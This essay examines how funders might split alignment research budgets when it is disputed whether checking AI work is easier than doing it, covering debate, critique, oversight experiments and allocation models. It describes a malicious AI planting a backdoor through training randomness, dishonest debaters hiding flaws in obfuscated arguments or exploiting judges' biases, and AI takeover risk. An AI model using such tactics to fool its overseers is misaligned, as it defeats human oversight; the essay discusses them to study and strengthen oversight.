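# How to fund alignment research when it is disputed whether checking AI work is easier than doing it

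## What the verification premise claims and which research depends on it

AI alignment is research that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend. It is separate from making them more capable, since a capable system can still pursue the wrong goals. AI companies, charitable foundations and governments pay for alignment research, and they have to choose among programmes that rest on different assumptions about future AI. Many of these programmes assume that people will be able to tell good work from bad even when an AI did the work and no human could have done it.

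Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method behind today's chatbots, trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. It works well where people can rate them. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Jan Leike (2022) recalls that about 50,000 human comparisons improved human raters' scores for OpenAI's InstructGPT as much as making the model a hundred times larger would have. Leike worked on alignment at OpenAI then and does so at Anthropic now. Less than three months after that essay, Leike (2023) sketched a chart of the method's limit in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. The difficulty of the tasks AI can attempt rises as AI progresses, while the difficulty of the tasks people can reliably judge stays constant. Leike expected RLHF to start failing about where the two lines cross.

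In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), Leike still described the field as working "on easy mode" because researchers could read and understand what the models produced. Evan Hubinger, in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), likewise thinks most current models are fairly well aligned but worries about later ones.

### The research a funder chooses among

Scalable oversight covers methods that use AI help to let people supervise AI work they could not judge alone. In a 2023 talk, Leike gave the example of a language model that writes an entire code base, with more subtle bugs than any reviewer would find. A second model points to a line and to an input on which that line fails, so the reviewer only has to check this one claim. Of all the research lines, this one relies most on human judgement, because its purpose is to improve that judgement.

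Weak-to-strong training means training a stronger model on a weaker supervisor's labels, in the hope that it generalises beyond the supervisor's mistakes. The labels can be wrong fairly often, so the people who write them don't need to be as accurate. Somebody still has to find out whether the strong model learned what the labellers meant or copied their errors.

Interpretability is the study of a model's internal workings. A researcher might look for signs of deception in the model's internal activity rather than in its text. This gives people a second way to check the model, provided they can judge whether an account of its internals is correct.

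A formal guarantee is a machine-checkable proof that a system meets a specification, which is a precise, formal statement of what the system must or must not do. A computer checks the proof, but people still have to judge whether the specification is right. The alignment researcher John Wentworth (2024), in the discussion under *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, imagines an AI giving him a proof that a particular refrigerator is the best for him. He would not be able to tell whether the proof made the right assumptions about his values.

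Agent foundations is mathematical and conceptual work on what agency, goals and optimisation are, and it aims for concepts precise enough to build on. It mostly produces definitions, theorems and arguments. According to Leike, alignment researchers largely disagree about whether any given conceptual piece is real progress. Other theoretical work stays closer to actual models. Winer (2026) writes in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* that the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a theory group, hopes to work out from a model's learned algorithm how often the model would behave catastrophically, even if no test has ever produced such behaviour.

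Governance covers the laws, international agreements and company rules that determine what developers may build and how fast. A funder might pay for the design of a licensing regime, or for work towards a halt in AI development. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports Paul Christiano calling for one such halt, in which AI companies would stop their work on better algorithms now. Governance work doesn't require anyone to judge AI-written research, but how much delay is worth funding depends on whether anyone can judge it.

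### What the premise says

The verification premise is the claim that judging work remains easier than producing it, even when the work is done by AI and is beyond unaided human ability. In a 2022 essay, Leike states the general principle as "evaluation is easier than generation" and gives several examples. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, shoppers can compare smartphones without knowing how to build one, and employers spend far less time judging their staff's work than the staff spend doing it.

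Academic review is the example closest to alignment. Leike estimates that a paper for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, takes more than 1,000 hours to write, while four reviews of it take about 12 hours in total. Yet in an experiment on the conference's reviewing, committees agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject. This is weaker evidence that review works than it looks, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of papers at random would agree 62.5% of the time, and reviewers can agree and both be wrong.

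Leike also gives exceptions, where checking is harder than doing. It is easier to write your own signature than to tell whether a scribble is your signature, and easier to encrypt a picture of a dog than to recognise the encrypted file as one. Wentworth has added that anyone can write a program that halts, but no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program will halt. Cases where whoever did the work wants to mislead the reviewer are more worrying for alignment. A malicious AI could plant a backdoor in a new model by controlling only the random numbers in its training, and a reviewer who did not know the trick would pass the code. Leike concedes that if reviewers dare not run a program before approving it, rewriting it from scratch may be easier than finding the hidden flaw.

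Leike also gives an argument that does not depend on examples. If people cannot evaluate alignment research more easily than they can produce it, then human research is in trouble too, because whoever found a solution could not convince anyone else to use it. In a 2022 online exchange about Leike's plan to automate alignment research, one participant answered that people are more likely to make the opposite mistake and adopt a bad solution, because they accept informal arguments too readily. Both problems could exist, and either one should concern a funder.

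### Four positions

The participants in that 2022 exchange, and in a later one under Wentworth's post, held at least four different views of the premise, although people arguing about it in public often treat it as one claim to accept or reject.

The strong form of the premise is that unaided experts will accept almost no bad alignment proposals. They may reject many good ones, but this matters little because an AI can generate more with additional computing time. Leike reasoned that if the strong form held, something close to ordinary RLHF would be enough to train a first useful AI alignment researcher. He thought it was unlikely to be true, but did not rule it out for the earliest systems that could do alignment research.

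Another participant illustrated the danger with invented numbers. Suppose that 2^200 possible proposals look promising to a reviewer and that 2^100 of these are correct. A system that picks at random among the promising-looking proposals then has a 2^−100 chance of picking a correct one, which is effectively zero. Selecting more strongly for looking promising cannot help, since every candidate already does, so something else has to select for correctness.

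Wentworth made a similar counting argument, and Christiano, who heads ARC and helped invent RLHF, objected that it applies just as well to human authors, who do sometimes write proposals that are both persuasive and right. Wentworth replied that people can observe their own reasoning as they write, whereas an AI's reasoning may be so foreign that faking a readable line of thought is easier for it than following one. Christiano thought the answer depended largely on the length of the review. Fooling a quick reviewer is easier than doing good work. Under a long review, with well-informed critics looking for holes, he expected good work to become the easier option, depending on the kind of work. If that is right, how much effort checking takes matters as much as whether checking is possible.

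The weak form claims that people using AI are better at judging alignment research than at generating it. Leike defended this version and was fairly optimistic about it. Christiano has made the same case about software, arguing that it is extremely hard to tell whether a program has a security hole but quite easy to confirm a correct report of one, and that AI systems can write the reports. Critics answer that a reviewer who confirms ten reported bugs still does not know whether there is an eleventh. People need to know whether any flaws remain in research that will shape the next generation of AI.

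Evidence since then has not settled the matter. Leike wrote in January 2026 that Anthropic's team had spent a good part of 2025 on scalable oversight for "hard fuzzy tasks", which lack a crisp standard of success, and had made little progress. The team was not sure why, but its best guess was that the fuzzy tasks it had labels for do not benefit from reasoning. If so, the test tasks partly explain the failure. Leike still expected human researchers to be able to read and understand the work of an AI that does alignment research at human level, since alignment is their own field. The full premise is broader, since it also covers work beyond human ability.

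On the domain-dependent view, whether checking work is easier than doing it depends on the field. Christiano argued in 2022 that the gap between recognising and producing good work is massive in mathematics, physics and computer science, and small in fields where everything depends on complicated judgements. Alignment looked to him "somewhere in the middle", though its strands differ a good deal. Wentworth replied that checking is easy only in fields that already have robust formal concepts, which alignment lacks. He uses this to argue for agent foundations research. Christiano answered that recognising a robust concept is also much easier than inventing one.

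Later writers have tried to identify which strands of alignment research are easier to check. Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, is most hopeful about research that people can evaluate through experiments and formal methods, and would use it to help automate the remaining conceptual work safely. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, distinguish problems that have public benchmarks from those that don't. Deception and sycophancy have them, so researchers can use a score to tell whether a fix worked. Scalable oversight is itself a hard-to-supervise task, meaning one that has no clear evaluation criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Even where benchmarks exist, somebody has to design them. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, separates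 empirical research, conceptual research and the direct work of making particular systems more aligned, and counts benchmark design as conceptual, although it is often the hardest step in an empirical project. A funder can therefore pay for many checkable results without anyone having established that they are relevant.

Wentworth denies the premise and argues that hidden flaws are the norm in delegated work. In a 2024 post, he writes that if you picked a random object in his house and researched it in depth, it would usually turn out to be bad in ways that the buyer never noticed and would gladly have paid to avoid. His example in the discussion is a sore neck caused by a chair, desk and screen at slightly wrong angles. The user adjusts without thinking, and the cause takes some effort to work out. Manufacturers have no reason to fix faults that buyers don't notice. Wentworth expects alignment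 work that people delegate to AI to go wrong in the same way, because they don't know what to pay attention to.

Leike and Wentworth use consumer goods to support opposite conclusions. Leike's example is a shopper who can rank the phones in a shop, while Wentworth's is a shopper who misses a defect that all of them share. Both can be right about shopping, but the shared defect is the greater worry for alignment, because the best of a hundred proposals is no use if all hundred have the same fatal flaw. Still, such examples are only limited evidence against the premise. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, objected in a comment on the post that the premise is comparative, so a keyboard with unnoticed faults counts against it only if building a better keyboard from scratch would be easier than noticing them.

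Wentworth made a better argument later in the same discussion, one that does not depend on the example of household goods. He argued that if a system has even one property that is both necessary for human survival and hard to verify, that property blocks delegation, however easy the others are to check. His candidates include whether the system is strategically deceptive and whether its notion of "human" or "dead" extends to new situations as ours does. Mark Xu of ARC replied that strategic deception takes many forms, some of which people can detect, and that studying the simple ones can guide the search for the rest.

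Wentworth presents all this as his difference from Christiano. The post gives Wentworth's "best guess" at Christiano's view, though readers often take it as a statement of what Christiano thinks. Wentworth guesses that Christiano believes verifying solutions is generally easy and that delegation therefore fundamentally works. Xu called this picture inaccurate and pointed out that Christiano regards hiring as hard precisely because it is hard to verify whether someone is good at their job. Christiano did not reply, but his 2022 comments fit Xu's account better. In them, he said one way delegation could fail is that overseeing alignment work might be very hard, because it is hard to tell what counts as progress.

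### The premise is not a forecast that things will go well

Someone who thinks AI-written research is fairly easy to check can still expect disaster. Christiano gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, and *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026), a report for Forbes Australia, quotes him warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". By takeover, he meant AI systems pursuing their own goals, with people as powerless to stop them as a private citizen would be to stop the US military (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*).

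A few days later, in an interview that Patel (2026) published as *Paul Christiano*, he put the risk over the next year nearer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly higher if developers go ahead at full speed without precautions that slow them down. Patel summarises his view as being that no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control, and that the hope is that AIs work out the solution while AI development is accelerating. People would then have to recognise a correct solution under great time pressure, when it came from systems they had reason to distrust.

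Wentworth holds the reverse combination of views. He puts roughly zero probability on the view he ascribes to Christiano, yet sees a significant chance of successfully handing most alignment work over to AI. So a funder cannot infer someone's position on checking from how worried they are.

Researchers are not close to agreement. In August 2026 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing pessimist about alignment, debated scalable oversight with Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution. Yudkowsky opened by saying that current human institutions cannot align superhuman systems. Irving signalled strong disagreement, according to gustaf's *Transcript* (2026).

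### What this means for money

A funder can plan for an easy-checking case, in which the verification premise holds for alignment research, and a hard-checking case, in which it does not. Money that does a great deal of good in one case may be wasted in the other. If a foundation spends everything on AI-assisted review and checking is hard, it gets reviewers whose approval means little, and perhaps a developer who proceeds because they approved. If it spends everything on agent foundations and checking is easy, AI researchers may reach the same results soon afterwards at a fraction of the cost, with people able to see that the results are correct. Paying for a slowdown is more worthwhile if checking is hard, because the alternative is then to act on research that nobody can vouch for.

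In the discussion of Wentworth's post, Shah doubts that so much should depend on the premise. He imagines developers who already have AIs somewhat smarter than people and must align the next, smarter ones. If the present AIs are aligned, using them for the work improves the odds, and if they are not, more research by humans alone probably would not have changed much. He concludes that developers should delegate in either case, and that the difficulty of checking hardly affects this decision, though he grants that it matters to whether to work on slowing AI down. His argument also takes the speed of AI progress as given and starts once the first such AIs exist, whereas a funder is spending before then, partly on finding out whether those AIs are aligned. And if Christiano is right that the strands of alignment differ in how hard they are to check, the same funder may receive grant applications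 of both kinds.

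## How to split a budget when the answer is unknown

A simple model shows which of a funder's beliefs matter most to the split. Suppose a funder divides a budget between two lines of research. Line O is useful only in the easy-checking case, and scalable oversight is the closest real example. Line T is useful only in the hard-checking case, as agent foundations might be. The funder assigns probability p to the easy-checking case and 1 − p to the hard-checking case, and has to spend the money before learning which holds. Real lines of research are less clear-cut.

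### How fast returns diminish

Let x be the share of the budget that goes to O, which leaves 1 − x for T. Let f(x) be the good that a line does with share x if its case holds. Assume for now that the stakes are equal, so that a given share does as much good through O in the easy case as through T in the hard case. The expected value of the split is then

p · f(x) + (1 − p) · f(1 − x)

and the funder looks for the x that makes this largest.

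Under linear returns, the tenth million dollars does as much good as the first. At p = 0.7, a dollar is worth 0.7 if spent on O and 0.3 if spent on T, however much each line already has. O therefore gets the whole budget, as it would even at p = 0.51.

The best projects usually get funded first, so later money does less good. The funder should then split the budget so that the last dollar in each line does equal expected good. Under square-root returns, where four times the money does twice the good, the ratio of O's money to T's is p² to (1 − p)². At p = 0.7 that is 0.49 to 0.09, which gives O about 84% of the budget. Under logarithmic returns, where each doubling of the money adds the same amount of good, the ratio is p to 1 − p, and O gets 70%. Two funders who agree about checking but disagree about returns could therefore give T nothing or almost a third of the budget.

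The logarithmic case has some theoretical support. Cotton-Barratt imagines a research field with similar numbers of problems at each order of magnitude of difficulty, and no link between how hard a problem is and how much good its solution does. If researchers solve the easy problems first, each further order of magnitude costs about ten times as much as the last and does about as much good. The argument assumes that no single discovery is worth far more than all the others, which may not be true of alignment.

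Karnofsky, who co-founded the foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), gave a rough estimate of returns in *Worldview Diversification* (2016). For causes such as farm animal welfare and risks from advanced AI, he thought ten times the money would accomplish about twice as much once a funder was giving tens of millions of dollars a year. On that estimate, returns grow with roughly the 0.3 power of spending, between the square root and the logarithm, and O gets about 77%. The estimate is one person's intuition from ten years ago, and the field has changed a great deal since.

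### Adding a line that pays either way

We can add a third line, B, that does some good in both cases, as training more alignment researchers might. We give it a weight of 0.6 in each case, meaning that doubling B's money does 60% as much good as doubling O's if checking is easy, or T's if checking is hard. Under logarithmic returns, each line's share is proportional to its expected weight. These weights are p for O, 1 − p for T and 0.6 for B, which add up to 1.6.

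An optimist with p = 0.7 would give 43.75% of the budget to O, 18.75% to T and 37.5% to B. A pessimist with p = 0.3 would give 18.75% to O, 43.75% to T and 37.5% to B. Because they agree on B's share, they could run a foundation together and fund B immediately while they debate how to split the rest between O and T.

This agreement depends partly on the shape of returns. If returns were linear, neither person would fund B, because each expects 0.7 from their favourite line and only 0.6 from B, while someone with p = 0.5 would give B the whole budget.

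The exact swap between O and T also requires success to be worth the same in both cases. Suppose success through T in the hard case were worth twice as much as success through O in the easy case. If B's weight stayed at 0.6, the optimist would give B about 32% and the pessimist about 26%. B's share stays at 37.5% only if its payoff in the hard case also doubles.

### Other people's money

The percentages so far describe how the whole field should spend. A single funder adds to what others already spend, so it should decide by marginal value, the good done by the next unit of money. Under logarithmic returns, the marginal value of O is p divided by total spending on O, and the marginal value of T is (1 − p) divided by total spending on T.

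In an invented example, the field already spends $90 million on O and $10 million on T, and a funder with $20 million is 70% confident that checking is easy. The first dollar for T is worth 0.3/10 and the first dollar for O is worth 0.7/90, so the dollar for T is worth nearly four times as much. Even after all $20 million has gone to T, another dollar there is worth 0.3/30, or 0.0100, compared with about 0.0078 for O. The funder should therefore give everything to T, even though T probably won't prove useful. O should get some of the money only if the funder's confidence is above 75%, and all of it only above about 92%.

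Splitting the $20 million by confidence, with $14 million for O and $6 million for T, does about a quarter less expected good, though it looks more balanced. The 70/30 rule applies to the field's total spending, and in this example the field has already spent too much on O.

In another essay, Cotton-Barratt expresses the marginal value of work on a problem as the benefit of solving it, times a measure of tractability, divided by the resources already invested. These terms correspond to the scale, tractability and neglectedness that the charity evaluator GiveWell and the careers organisation 80,000 Hours use to compare causes. Neglectedness here is one divided by past spending, so a line of research that has received a ninth as much money scores nine times as high on this factor. But neglectedness is easy to overuse. If T has little money because researchers tried it and found nothing to do,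 its tractability is also low, which can cancel out its higher neglectedness.

The case for T also weakens if returns diminish more slowly. Here is the same funder, with p = 0.7 and equal stakes throughout:

| Returns | Share of a new field's budget for O | Best use of $20 million when others spend $90 million on O and $10 million on T |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 100% | All to O |
| Square-root | About 84% | $11.4 million to O, $8.6 million to T |
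| Karnofsky's estimate | About 77% | $2.5 million to O, $17.5 million to T |
| Logarithmic | 70% | All to T |

Current spending may also be the wrong number to divide by. If the problem needs solving by some date, later funders will add money before then, which reduces the value of a dollar given now. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) includes this future spending in a model very like the one above. The paper compares safety work for two scenarios, one in which AI arrives within 20 years and one in which it arrives in 20 to 70 years. Each scenario's value is its probability times the chance that one more unit of work would solve the problem.

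Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute estimated, at the median, that early AI was only 0.22 times as likely as late AI, but that present work was 1.5 times as relevant to it and the late scenario would receive ten times the resources. Multiplying these gives 3.3, so work on the early scenario was about three times as valuable as work on the late one. A second version of the model assumed that work attracts more work, so that a gift today raises all later spending by the same percentage. In that version, work on the late scenario was about one and a half times as valuable. Only five people estimated how many times the resources the late scenario would get, and their answers ranged from 1.4 to 30. Using the lowest guess instead of the median also reverses the first result.

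### When one success is enough

The model adds up the good done by each line. But in research, often only the best result counts, because nobody needs the second-best solution. Dasgupta and Maskin (1987), in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, modeled this situation with two research teams that each choose a project from a range. In their model, the closer the two projects are, the more likely they are to succeed or fail together. Society gets the value of the better result, and the winning team takes the whole reward.

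They found that the teams choose projects that are too similar. If one team chooses a project less like its rival's, it becomes more likely that one will succeed when the other fails. Society benefits from this, but the team that changed its project gets no reward when only its rival succeeds. The proof assumes that unusual projects cost more and that the two teams are alike, so it doesn't show how similar alignment projects are. But it gives a funder a reason not to treat the field's present split as the researchers' collective judgement of what is best.

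Suppose each O project has an 80% chance of success if checking is easy and none if it is hard, and T projects are the reverse. If the probability p that checking is easy is 0.7, two O projects give a 67% chance of at least one success, while one of each gives 80%. Adding more O projects can never raise the chance above 70%, because they are correlated bets that all fail if checking is hard. Mixing loses its advantage when each project is much less likely to succeed. At a 50% chance of success instead of 80%, a second O project is slightly better than a first T project.

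Dasgupta and Maskin allow one general exception to holding several projects at once, when increasing returns outweigh the benefit. If a line of research achieves nothing until it has, say, ten researchers and a computing budget, splitting a small grant between O and T can leave both too small to work.

### What the money can change in each case

So far the stakes have been equal in both cases. When they differ, and returns are logarithmic, O's share of the field's budget is pE / (pE + (1 − p)H), where E and H are the stakes in the easy and hard cases. "Stakes" here means how much good extra research money does in a case, which can be little even when the danger is high. At p = 0.7, halving E reduces O's share from 70% to 54%, and halving H instead raises it to 82%.

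There is a good argument for lowering the easy-case stakes. AI companies need their models to do what customers ask, and Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) describes techniques for training models to be more helpful and honest as often economically valuable. Companies would pay for some of this work even if donors paid for none. Their spending already lowers the marginal value of O because it adds to the total. They may also spend less when a donor spends more. If a company cuts 50 cents for every dollar a donor gives to O, the donor's dollar buys only half a dollar of extra research, and 0.7/90 in the example becomes 0.35/90. The loss is smaller if the company puts the money it saves into other safety work. A donor's grant might also attract company money by showing that an idea works.

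The economic model in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) gives a similar result for computing power. If much safety progress happens without dedicated computing power, extra computing power for safety helps relatively little, and slowing down AI research helps more because it leaves more time for that progress.

The stakes may also be low if checking is hard. Anthropic divides the possible difficulty of AI safety into optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic scenarios. In the optimistic ones, existing techniques are nearly enough and the stakes of its work are much lower. In the pessimistic ones, safety is essentially unsolvable and research is "unlikely to move the needle much". Anthropic expects research to make the most difference in the intermediate ones. These scenarios describe how hard safety is, not how hard checking is, but a funder can apply the same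 reasoning to T. If checking is hard and theory would need 50 years to produce anything usable, a dollar for T does almost no good in the case it was meant for. For this reason, someone can be 70% sure that checking is hard and still put most of their money into O.

### Rules that rely less on the probability

The methods above maximise expected value, which requires a number for p. The economist Charles Manski favours the minimax-regret rule for choices where no probability is credible. The statistician Leonard Savage proposed the rule in 1951. Regret is the difference between the best result available in a case and the result the funder gets. Under the rule, the funder picks the split whose largest possible regret is smallest.

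With linear returns and equal stakes, as before, a funder who gives a share x to O has a regret of 1 − x if checking turns out to be easy, because everything should have gone to O, and a regret of x if it turns out to be hard. The larger of the two is smallest at x = 1/2, so the funder splits the money evenly, whereas maximizing expected value would have put all of it into O. Manski (2025) gives the general formula for two options in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*. Here, T's share is M(T) / [M(O) + M(T)], where M(T) is the most the funder could lose by backing only O when T was right, and M(O) is the reverse. If M(T) is twice M(O), T gets two-thirds. The formula doesn't include the probability that checking is easy, so at equal stakes even a funder who is 99% sure that it is easy gives half the money to T.

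That is hard to accept for anyone with real evidence about whether checking is easier. How much expected value an even split loses again depends on returns. At p = 0.7 with linear returns, an even split achieves 71% of the best expected value. With square-root returns it achieves 93%, slightly more than putting everything into O would.

Another rule, maximin, picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The outcome is probably worse if checking is hard, however the funder splits the budget. A funder using maximin would then consider only that case and give everything to T, even if improving the outcome if checking is easy would do far more good.

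Manski (2009), in *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness*, illustrates splitting with an invented disease, x-pox, which kills everyone who goes untreated. One of two treatments works, but nobody knows which, and taking both is fatal. A health agency that gives each treatment to half the population is certain to save half. Manski thinks one can reasonably argue either for this or for giving everyone the same treatment. The comparison with alignment is limited in a way Manski notes for climate policy, where a government can vary its rules between emitters but everybody shares one climate. Similarly, a funder can divide grants between O and T, but if a developer trusts the wrong research and releases a dangerous system, the people who funded the other line are exposed to it too.

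Karnofsky's worldview diversification departs less from expected-value reasoning than minimax regret does. He defines a worldview as a set of highly debatable beliefs that favours a certain kind of giving, and he recommends putting significant resources behind each worldview that the funder finds highly plausible. In his example, one of ten worldviews is five times as good as each of the other nine. If ten times the money does only twice the good, putting everything into the best one yields 10 units, while spreading the money evenly yields 5 + 9 = 14. Spreading the money therefore has the higher expected value, because returns diminish within each worldview.

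He also explains when it fails. His foundation estimated that campaigns for caged hens did about 10,000 times as much good per dollar as the best malaria charity if a year of a hen's life counts as much as a year of a person's. If hens don't matter morally, the campaigns did no good. A risk-neutral funder could therefore back the campaigns even with only a 1% chance that hens count that much. The dispute about checking has no obvious gap of that size, because O and T aim at the same outcome.

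Another of his arguments applies less well here. People with different values who don't know which of them will become rich might agree that whoever does will give something to everyone's causes. Optimists and pessimists about checking mostly share their values and disagree about a fact, so they have less to bargain over. *Update on cause prioritization at Open Philanthropy* (Karnofsky, 2018) includes such fairness agreements as one input to dividing capital among "buckets" for different worldviews. Other inputs include the credence in each worldview and the total value at stake, which are close to p and the stakes in the model.

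Karnofsky doesn't recommend diversifying to someone who gives $100 or even $100,000 a year. The example with $90 million and $10 million supports this, because a donor that small barely changes either total and should give everything to whichever line is better at the margin. Research managers have another reason to be cautious about relying on expected value alone. *The optimal management of research portfolios* argues that risky projects are harder to monitor, and that managers who ignore this will choose too many of them.

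### Objections to the model

Checking may instead be easy for experiments and hard for conceptual work, as the domain-dependent view holds, in which case O and T both do some good. Suppose a funder assigns a 50% probability to easy checking, 20% to hard checking and 30% to a mixed case in which each line does half its usual good. Under logarithmic returns, O gets 65% of the budget, compared with 71% if the funder ignored the mixed case and kept the same odds between the other two. Adding a case in which no research helps would leave the split unchanged, but it would lower the value of the whole budget relative to spending on something else, such as slowing AI development.

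The model leaves out the harm that research can do. Oversight that doesn't work might persuade a developer to go ahead. If O does half as much harm in the hard case as it does good in the easy case, its weight at p = 0.7 falls from 0.7 to 0.55, and its share of the budget falls from 70% to about 65%. The reduction is larger for a pessimist. At p = 0.3, O's weight becomes negative, so O should get nothing.

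The weights are guesses. Karnofsky calls most of the parameters in such calculations "very poorly grounded and non-robust", and nobody has measured the 0.6 for B or the shape of returns in alignment. Errors in p cause fairly small losses when returns diminish quickly. Under logarithmic returns, a field that splits its money 70/30 loses the equivalent of 8% of its budget if the right probability was 0.5, and 29% if it was 0.3. A funder could compare these losses with the cost of research to narrow down p before allocating the money. Errors about stakes or about what others will spend can be much larger, judging by the guesses, which range from 1.4 to 30.

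If returns are logarithmic, the funder also has to spend something on every line that has any chance of paying off, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. For a very unlikely line, that could be a millionth of the budget, which is too small to be a usable grant. Cotton-Barratt warns that the logarithmic approximation can break down at the beginning or end of a field, and a line of research that no one has worked on is at its beginning. One fix is to assume that each line makes some progress without the funder. If that progress equals what a tenth of the budget would buy, a funder who gives the hard-checking case less than about an 8% chance should spend nothing on T.

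## Scalable oversight and weak-to-strong training

In the budget model, scalable oversight represented research that is useful only if checking is easy. It actually covers several methods that rely on the verification premise at different points. Weak-to-strong training relies on it least.

### What is left for the human to judge

Critique is the simplest method. In Leike's example, one model points out bugs in another model's code. The person judges narrow claims about faults instead of the whole work, which helps only if the critic finds the faults that matter and the person can tell real faults from invented ones. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which AI critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, although the critics sometimes made problems up. Larger models in those experiments were better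 critics, but their own output was also harder to criticise, so it isn't obvious that reviewing gets easier as both the critics and the work improve.

Recursive reward modelling uses AI help for every part of an evaluation. AI helpers are first trained on small tasks people can rate themselves. People then use the helpers to rate a harder task, and those ratings train an AI that can help with even harder ones. For example, a reviewer assessing a proposed test for deception might have one helper check the statistics, another summarise similar experiments and a third look for ways a dishonest model could pass, and then read their short reports instead of all the data.

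When a task is split up, each part has to be easier to judge than the whole. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that some parts will remain hard judgement calls, such as how much an experiment on one deliberately misaligned model reveals about whether the next model is covertly pursuing its own goals. They think splitting still helps if each part is easier than the original task, but they call it an open question how far this is true of alignment research. Someone also has to combine the answers, which is harder when the answers can share the same mistake.

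Debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, has two AIs argue for opposing answers. A judge picks the winner, and training rewards the winner and penalizes the loser. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI that submits a large change to a program. Its opponent claims that one function returns the wrong value. The first AI traces the function step by step, and the opponent disputes a step that calls a software library. Soon they are arguing about which version of the library the company runs, and the judge only has to look that up.

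In the original theory of debate, a judge with little computing power can reach the right answer on problems far too complex for the judge to solve alone, but the proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) measures human effort by how many bits of the transcript the judge must inspect, and argues that this number stays small even for complex tasks. Debate helps in practice only if an honest debater can lead the judge to a small claim that exposes the other side's error. If false arguments are just as easy to make convincing, the judge learns only which debater argues better.

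### How well judges do with help

In early experiments, debate helped judges when the debaters could quote from a text the judges could not see. The advantage shrank when the judges could read the text too, so part of the gain probably came from debaters supplying evidence rather than from better checking. Reviewers of alignment research will often have the evidence but struggle to interpret it.

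In a study by Elasky and colleagues, a stronger model answered 976 programming problems or 120 abstract puzzles, a critic agreed or disagreed with each answer, and a weaker model with access to everything judged whether the answer was right. For comparison, the stronger model defended its answers without a critic. The judge's score gave equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. Adding the critic raised that score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairs of models and made no clear difference in the other two.

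The critic helped where it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and where the judge checked its claims instead of summarising them. There were only five critic-judge pairs, and the three that benefited were also the most capable, so general ability may explain some of the pattern. But if the pattern holds, critique adds little when the AI can't judge the research better than the person it is helping. Where critique did help, judges improved mostly by approving fewer wrong answers, and a single critique worked about as well as a longer exchange.

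*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 participants in all. In the main one, each person chose between two statements about an unfamiliar technology, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, which is only somewhat better than the 50% expected from guessing. Hearing from a single AI that argued for one assigned answer did not help. Weighted voting among several judges did better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

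The results for AI judges were mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance. The accuracy of AI judges matters for cost because a developer can't have a person check every answer in a training run.

Debaters can also win by exploiting the judge's weaknesses. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) describes debates in which one side exploited a cognitive bias. Of the 188 judges who did not base their decision on inconsistencies in the arguments, 119 chose that side. The 13 people whose comments alluded to a bias chose it about as often as everyone else, so noticing the bias did not seem to protect them. Only two of the eight judges who did look for inconsistencies chose it. Eight judges are too few to prove much, but the result fits Elasky and colleagues' finding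 that judges need to check claims.

A less adversarial format may suit weak judges better. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), the AIs work together to reduce their disagreement to simpler points that the judge can verify. This method improved judges' accuracy by 12.9% on average.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

In the obfuscated-arguments problem, a dishonest debater hides an error by splitting an argument into many smaller claims. Suppose the question is whether a very large number is prime, and the number is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that it has factors, but no known method finds them quickly. The dishonest debater says the number is prime and splits this into many claims, each stating that there is no factor in a certain range. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't tell which,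 so it can't show the judge the error. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that the problem arose in earlier experiments without anyone trying to produce it.

Prover-estimator debate is a proposed response in which the opponent no longer has to find the flaw. A prover splits its claim into subclaims, and an estimator estimates the probability that each is true. The prover picks a subclaim to pursue and says whether its estimate is too high or too low. This repeats until the last round, when a human judges what remains. The prover earns a reward if the estimate was wrong in the direction the prover named.

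Suppose the prover splits a false claim into 100 subclaims, one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each subclaim a 1% chance of being false. Whichever one the prover picks is almost certainly true, so the estimate is off by about one percentage point and the prover earns almost nothing. The prover also gets a reward at the start for agreeing with the estimator's view of the original claim, but the estimator can deny it that reward by rating the claim improbable.

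An honest prover can win only if its argument is stable. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of changing. In an example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the claim is that most studies support a drug, and two-thirds of them do. The conclusion changes only if a quarter of the supporting studies are flawed, so ρ is 4. The argument is much less stable in the case that worries Wentworth, where several properties are each necessary for survival. If a system needs all of 50 properties to be safe, an error about any one of them overturns the conclusion, so ρ is 50.

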